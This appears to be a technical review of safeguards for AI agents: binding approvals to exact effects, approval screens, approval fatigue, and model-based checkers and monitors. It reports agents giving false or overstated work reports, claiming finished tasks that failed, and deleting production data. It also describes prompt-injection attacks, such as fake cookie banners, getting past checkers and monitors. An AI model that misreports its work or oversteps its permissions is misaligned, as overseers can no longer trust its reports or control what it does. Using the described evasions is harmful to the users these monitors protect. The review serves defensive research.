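EffectMatch compares the changes that the command made with the approved changes. If it can't establish that its list of the command's changes is complete, the outcome is "indeterminate". Otherwise, the outcome is "exact" if those changes match the approved ones and "diverged" if they don't. Repeats count, so two identical refunds don't match an approval for one. If a command makes an approved invoice update but a trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved, the outcome is "diverged", and EffectMatch undoes both changes.

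A system like this would have stopped the $51,800 transfer at step 2, because the only approval was for $43,650. The drawback of the one-use rule is that if the program crashes between steps 3 and 6, the database undoes the change but the approval is gone, so somebody has to approve the same action again.

Many outside services can't hold a change for inspection. For these services, EffectMatch restricts what the request may contain, sends it, and then inspects whatever evidence is available. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch stops any work that depends on that result, but it can't take back a payment or an email.

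### What the tests of EffectMatch showed

The researchers worked out in advance the correct results of 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks, and introduced faults such as a missing change or an altered value. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. A simpler safeguard, which undid the work whenever a tool reported an error, saved all 117 wrong results and blocked 12 correct ones in which the agent had repeated a step without changing the outcome.

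On three database tasks, a rule that checked only the command let through all 27 wrong results, because triggers caused the faults and the command looked normal. As expected, when EffectMatch ran without its one-use rule, all 20 replayed approvals produced a second effect.

These tests show that the comparison works when A is right, but not how often it would help, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves. In 108 runs with live agents, every agent reached the correct result, so EffectMatch had nothing to catch. It initially failed to save 3 of the 54 correct results it handled, which the researchers fixed by changing how those runs ended.

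The added computing time is small. EffectMatch added about 1 millisecond to a typical business task in a local simulator. On a PostgreSQL database, checking the exits raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Locks may matter more on a busy system, because EffectMatch locks every table it monitors until the change is permanent or undone. In the three database tasks, it locked 11 to 13 tables, including ones the task had no reason to change.

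Specifying the approved result probably takes the most work. Zhang and colleagues wrote the specifications for their 15 main tasks by hand and calculated the correct results separately. In one task, a customer wants to cancel what is left of an order after the phone has arrived but before its case has shipped. The approved result has to specify that only the case is cancelled, that the refund is 35, and that it goes back through the customer's original split payment, details that "cancel the order" leaves out.

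### What the person needs to see

The person who approves the action has to see the same detail. If the screen shows only "Cancel order ORD-7281", even a careful reader can't tell whether the phone is included, and binding that approval to the call would not make it any clearer what the person agreed to.

Kodathala and colleagues explain that, under European payment rules, the code a customer enters to approve a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. They argue that an agent's approval card should work the same way, with trusted software building the card from the call itself. Any explanation by the agent would go in a separate box marked as untrusted. A card in the agent's own words would repeat any mistake the agent had made about the target.

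Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of card using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of the bad requests when the card carried the agent's description and 98% when trusted software produced the description from the call. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so it is unknown how much human readers would benefit.

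If a call is hard to read, the approval prompt needs to do more than show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, 31 of which involved an uninformative approval prompt. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A volume ID like the one in the PocketOS case is also unclear, so the harness should add what it has looked up about the volume, such as "production" and "also deletes the backups". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action and give stronger warnings when recovery is difficult.

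For the roof reimbursement, a good card would show the $51,800 amount, the account it goes to, whether the bank can reverse the transfer, and that the amount is $8,150 more than the manager approved at 09:25. The last item is the most useful because a manager who remembers the earlier approval might otherwise mistake the card for a duplicate and click "yes".

### Approving without reading

Even a good card fails if nobody reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

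Studies of agents have found similar results. Before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Those are self-reports from a small group, but Yan's experiment measured behaviour. Participants who reviewed each action individually approved 96 of the 238 prompts for actions that went beyond the user's request, or 40%. They had nothing of their own at stake. People may be more careful with real money, or less careful after months of prompts.

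A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user wants an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A harness that learns to stop asking because the user always clicks "yes" could be learning from approvals the user gave without thinking.

Many people eventually turn off approval prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

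### The case for fewer requests

Each needless request makes a person less likely to read the next one, so a harness should not ask people about facts it can look up, such as whether a volume is in production. It should ask them about questions that depend on what they want and about actions that are hard to undo.

The harness can also combine requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which the user approves a whole plan once instead of approving every step. This works only if the plan is as specific as the separate requests would have been. Approval of a plan to "release the roof reimbursement" would cover a payment of either $43,650 or $51,800. A plan that lists each amount and recipient can replace ten prompts without making the approval less specific.

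Yan's participants blocked less overreach when they set broad rules in advance, which suggests that broad permissions are a poor way to reduce the number of requests. Participants who set these rules also approved 67% of the excessive actions that still led to a prompt. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% for people who reviewed each action, because the rules determined which actions led to a prompt.

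Narrower choices may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* tested prompts that offered limited permissions, such as access to one project's folder, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The system skipped later requests that fell within a limit the user had already set, which reduces interruptions. But a folder or a list of email addresses is still a much looser description than one payment of one amount. The harness should still ask before each transfer or deletion.

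## Whether a model can check the claim

A harness can look up which environment a volume is in, but it can't look up whether a script has a good reason to open a password file, or whether the button an agent is about to click does what the agent intends. A person could judge, but people stop reading when there are too many requests. Another language model can judge every request, sometimes for a fraction of a cent.

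How useful the model's answer is depends mainly on what the model reads before answering. The harness can ask the agent's own model again, show a second model the same screenshots and messages, or let a second model inspect the system independently.

### When a check is worth running

The share of actions in which an agent is wrong about its target and the action still runs is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors the checker misses. For example, suppose the agent is wrong about its target in 5% of its actions. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all actions are wrong and still run. If it misses 70%, because it reads the same misleading screenshot as the agent, the figure is 3.5%.

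A checker should be judged by its miss rate on the agent's own mistakes. One that catches 90% of random errors may do much worse on the agent's mistakes, because whatever misled the agent can mislead the checker too.

The checker also stops a share f of correct actions. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, B the cost of a false block and c the cost of running the check once. The check is worth running when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

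p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fB + c

Dividing both sides by p(1 − m) gives the smallest loss that justifies the check. The table assumes the checker stops 3% of correct actions, each false block costs $2 of somebody's time, and each check costs one cent.

| Agent's error rate | Break-even loss if the checker misses 10% | Break-even loss if it misses 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $7.70 | $23 |
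| 0.1% | $78 | $233 |

The check may not be worth running on calendar entries if the agent is very accurate, but in every row of the table it is worth running before the agent deletes a production database. The formula slightly overstates the check's value because it leaves out the work of sorting out a caught error.

### Asking the same model again

Asking the same model a second question adds no evidence and mostly repeats any error in the first answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on estimation questions, the errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. At 0.906, 30 answers from one model give about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. The exact figures may not carry over to choosing a record, because the paper tested small models on estimating quantities.

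A model's answer can also depend on which conversation the harness asks in. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. The models rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. A harness can avoid most of this bias by running the check in a new conversation.

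Starting a new conversation does not eliminate overconfidence, though. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. A new agent running the same model then read each patch, explored the code and estimated the chance that the patch was right. The last two rows show how well these estimates separated good patches from bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

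| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Separation, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Separation, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates less inflated, but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence in good and bad patches about equally, which a simple correction to its estimates could also do. The other two models separated good patches from bad ones better, but that could be chance.

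Other 2026 papers also find that agents are overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases, but must be recalibrated before it can be used as a probability. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools such as web search make the overconfidence worse. Training can help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for confidence that matches the outcome, and the agent learned to give a useful early warning of failure. However, it learned to predict which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at a task would fail, and a harness deciding whether to run a particular deletion needs a prediction about that attempt.

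### A second model with the same evidence

A different model has different blind spots, and using one as a second reviewer helps somewhat. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

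A second model is worse at checking the claim when its evidence includes the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told a customer the job was done when the database showed otherwise. This happened in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Five judge models read the transcripts, and none scored above 0.65 on the same separation measure, even with the full task specification. Confident wording made them more likely to believe the agent had finished, whether or not it had. A simple word-counting classifier trained on real outcomes scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

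In telecoms, where the simulated user could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were of this kind. The difference is large, but it comes from a single field, so something else about telecoms tasks may explain part of it.

### A second model that looks for itself

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example of how fresh evidence can help check a claim. A user asked an agent to silence notifications on a computer, and the agent reported clicking the "Do Not Disturb" switch. The recorded screenshots did not show whether the click had worked. A verifier then took a new screenshot, noticed a notification on the desktop, ran a few commands and found that the setting was still off.

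Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured the benefit of letting a checker inspect the machine. One checker judged the recorded screens in a single pass. The other could inspect the machine, including its files and databases, after the agent had finished. Both checkers used the same Gemini model as the agent, so the gain was not due to a more capable model. The table gives the percentage of failed tasks that each checker accepted and the percentage of successful tasks that it did not accept.

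| | Failures accepted, recorded screens | Failures accepted, fresh inspection | Successes not accepted, recorded screens | Successes not accepted, fresh inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4 | 7.7 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| Desktop | 27.9 | 13.9 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| Scientific software | 24.8 | 5.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Fresh inspection cut the miss rate by half or more. Part of the improvement comes from the second checker giving no verdict on 18% to 30% of tasks, which the table counts as not accepted. The second checker also did more work per task. *OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar advantage for ordinary code that reads an application's state. The code agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model reading screenshots agreed with them on 95.

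A transcript still contains evidence that the system lacks. For example, an agent may obey a malicious instruction without changing any file. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had a judge model look for harm that agents had done. It found 60% of 127 real cases from the transcript, 78% by inspecting the system, and 86% when a case counted as found if either method flagged it. False alarms on 86 harmless episodes rose from 6 with the transcript to 14 with system access. A single judge with both sources made about half as many lookups as the one with only system access, and missed more harm. Two separate checks may therefore be better than one judge with both sources.

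These inspections took 90 to 148 seconds on average and cost between 4 and 51 cents, depending on the model. That is too slow to do before every click but acceptable before an irreversible deletion. All of them ran after the agent had finished. Before an action runs, a checker can inspect the action's target and conditions, but not its result.

### When a false report becomes the next premise

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. They checked each of 435 reports against the record of what the agent had done. The reports came from real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57.

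To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, they studied a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. Some claims fall into more than one group:

- **Overstated success (69.3%).** An agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository.
- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** An agent reported "All clean" from one line of a checking tool's output, which showed only that the tool had run.
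- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** An agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause.
- **Evidence from the wrong thing (8.3%).** An agent reported production "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix, but the healthy result belonged to an older version of the code.

The last group is closest to the errors this report covers, because the evidence is real but concerns a different target. The 37.2% does not measure how often the target was wrong, and developers who agree to share their sessions may not be typical.

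A false report can do more harm in the middle of a task than at the end, because the harness keeps it in the prompt and later steps build on it. Suppose a backup command fails, but the agent writes "the backup exists" and then goes to delete the original. The deletion targets the right volume at its current version, and the user has approved it, partly because they believed there was a backup. It passes every check on the target and destroys the only copy. Similarly, a false report that "the tests passed" can lead an agent to release untested code. If the harness has since shortened the history, the error message may be gone and only the agent's false report left.

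The harness can make such a premise a condition of the action. Before the deletion, it queries the storage service for a complete backup made after the last change. Before the release, it checks the test result for the exact version being released.

Many other claims have no such record, but a model can help check them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a report and compare it with the record of the agent's work. They tested this method against simply asking the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims.

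| | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims missed | 40.3% | 13.0% |
| Faithful claims flagged | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The published rates imply that about 20% of the 2,356 claims in this test were unfaithful. By the formula above, about 8% of all claims would be unfaithful and go unnoticed with the plain question, and under 3% with FaithDetector. These figures treat the researchers' own labels as correct, so they leave out any errors that the labels and the detector share.

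### A model for what the rules leave open

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a model inside a reference monitor for coding agents. The monitor intercepts network requests and system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It first checks each request against a list of 60 general permissions and any decisions it has already made during the task. If none of these applies, the model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The model refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

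The list and the stored decisions settle nearly everything. An average task produced 28,167 decisions, and the model made about eight of them. The monitor added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. Without the model, when the monitor refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent could barely work:

| | No monitor | Rules only | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, of 340 | 99.4% | 0% | 10.6% |
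| Tasks completed without an attack | 71.5% | 8.2% | 72.9% |

In runs without an attack, the full monitor refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls. Only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a refused request. Blocking a small part of an action can therefore disrupt harmless work much less than blocking the whole action.

Most of the 36 successful attacks used an action that isn't clearly harmful in itself, such as reading a configuration file. The model also can't see what a program writes to a file, which limits how well it can judge some changes.

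The tests used deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well the model catches an honest mistake about a target. The model reads the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason, but it doesn't look up the target, so it could not have detected that the PocketOS volume was in production.

### A planner that never sees the screen

A misleading web page can't deceive a model that never reads it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a screen agent on this principle:

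1. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a complete program, with branches for the different things the screen might show.
2. As the program runs, a separate perception model describes the screen and supplies coordinates for clicks.
3. Another model call compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers yes or no.
4. Ordinary software follows the branch that fits the answer.

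Text on a page, even a hostile one, can't add an action that the planner did not write, such as a payment.

But the planner depends entirely on the perception model's report. If that model mistakes an advertisement for a cookie banner, the program follows the cookie branch and clicks the advertisement. The comparison in step 3 won't catch the mistake, because it tests the description, not the screen. A deception would have the same effect as a misreading, and the planner can't detect either one.

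The researchers tried checking the perception model's answer against the page's code and, separately, asking a second vision model. Some fake cookie banners got past each check because the attacker could control both the code and the picture. Slightly altered images also got past the second model, even when it was made so strict that it raised many false alarms. Adding the second model increased the total text processed from 1.9 times to 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent.

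The separation also makes the agent less capable. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved on its own, the separated version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. For a harness, the main benefit is that the separation limits the damage from a wrong report, which can still send a click to the wrong place but won't make the program add new steps.

### The case for trusting capable models more

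Better models need less checking. In Styles and Miller's office tasks, the best recent models rarely caused harm. Strict safeguards can do more harm than the errors they prevent. The entity gate more than halved task success, and AgentBouncer's rules were nearly useless without a model's judgment. If an agent is wrong in 0.1% of actions and a checker stops 3% of the correct ones, the checker will stop over 30 correct actions for every error it catches, and users will soon turn it off.

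This is a good argument for dropping checks on low-stakes, reversible actions. It is much weaker for a deletion that could destroy a company's data, because that loss is far above any break-even figure in the table.

A more capable checker can't make up for missing evidence. If a lookup shows only one of two matching customers, even a very capable checker reading the same result has no reason to object. Models' errors may also become more alike as models improve. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for an agent and its checker, the checker could miss a larger share of the agent's errors even as the agent makes fewer of them.

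Even with access to the system, a checker has to know what to look for. A different system also called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets judge models request inspections of the live machine. Without special training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 each agreed with the true outcome about 68% to 70% of the time. When asked whether every slide in a presentation had notes, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. After training on real outcomes, the 4-billion-parameter model instead looked for a single slide without notes, and its overall agreement rose to 74%.
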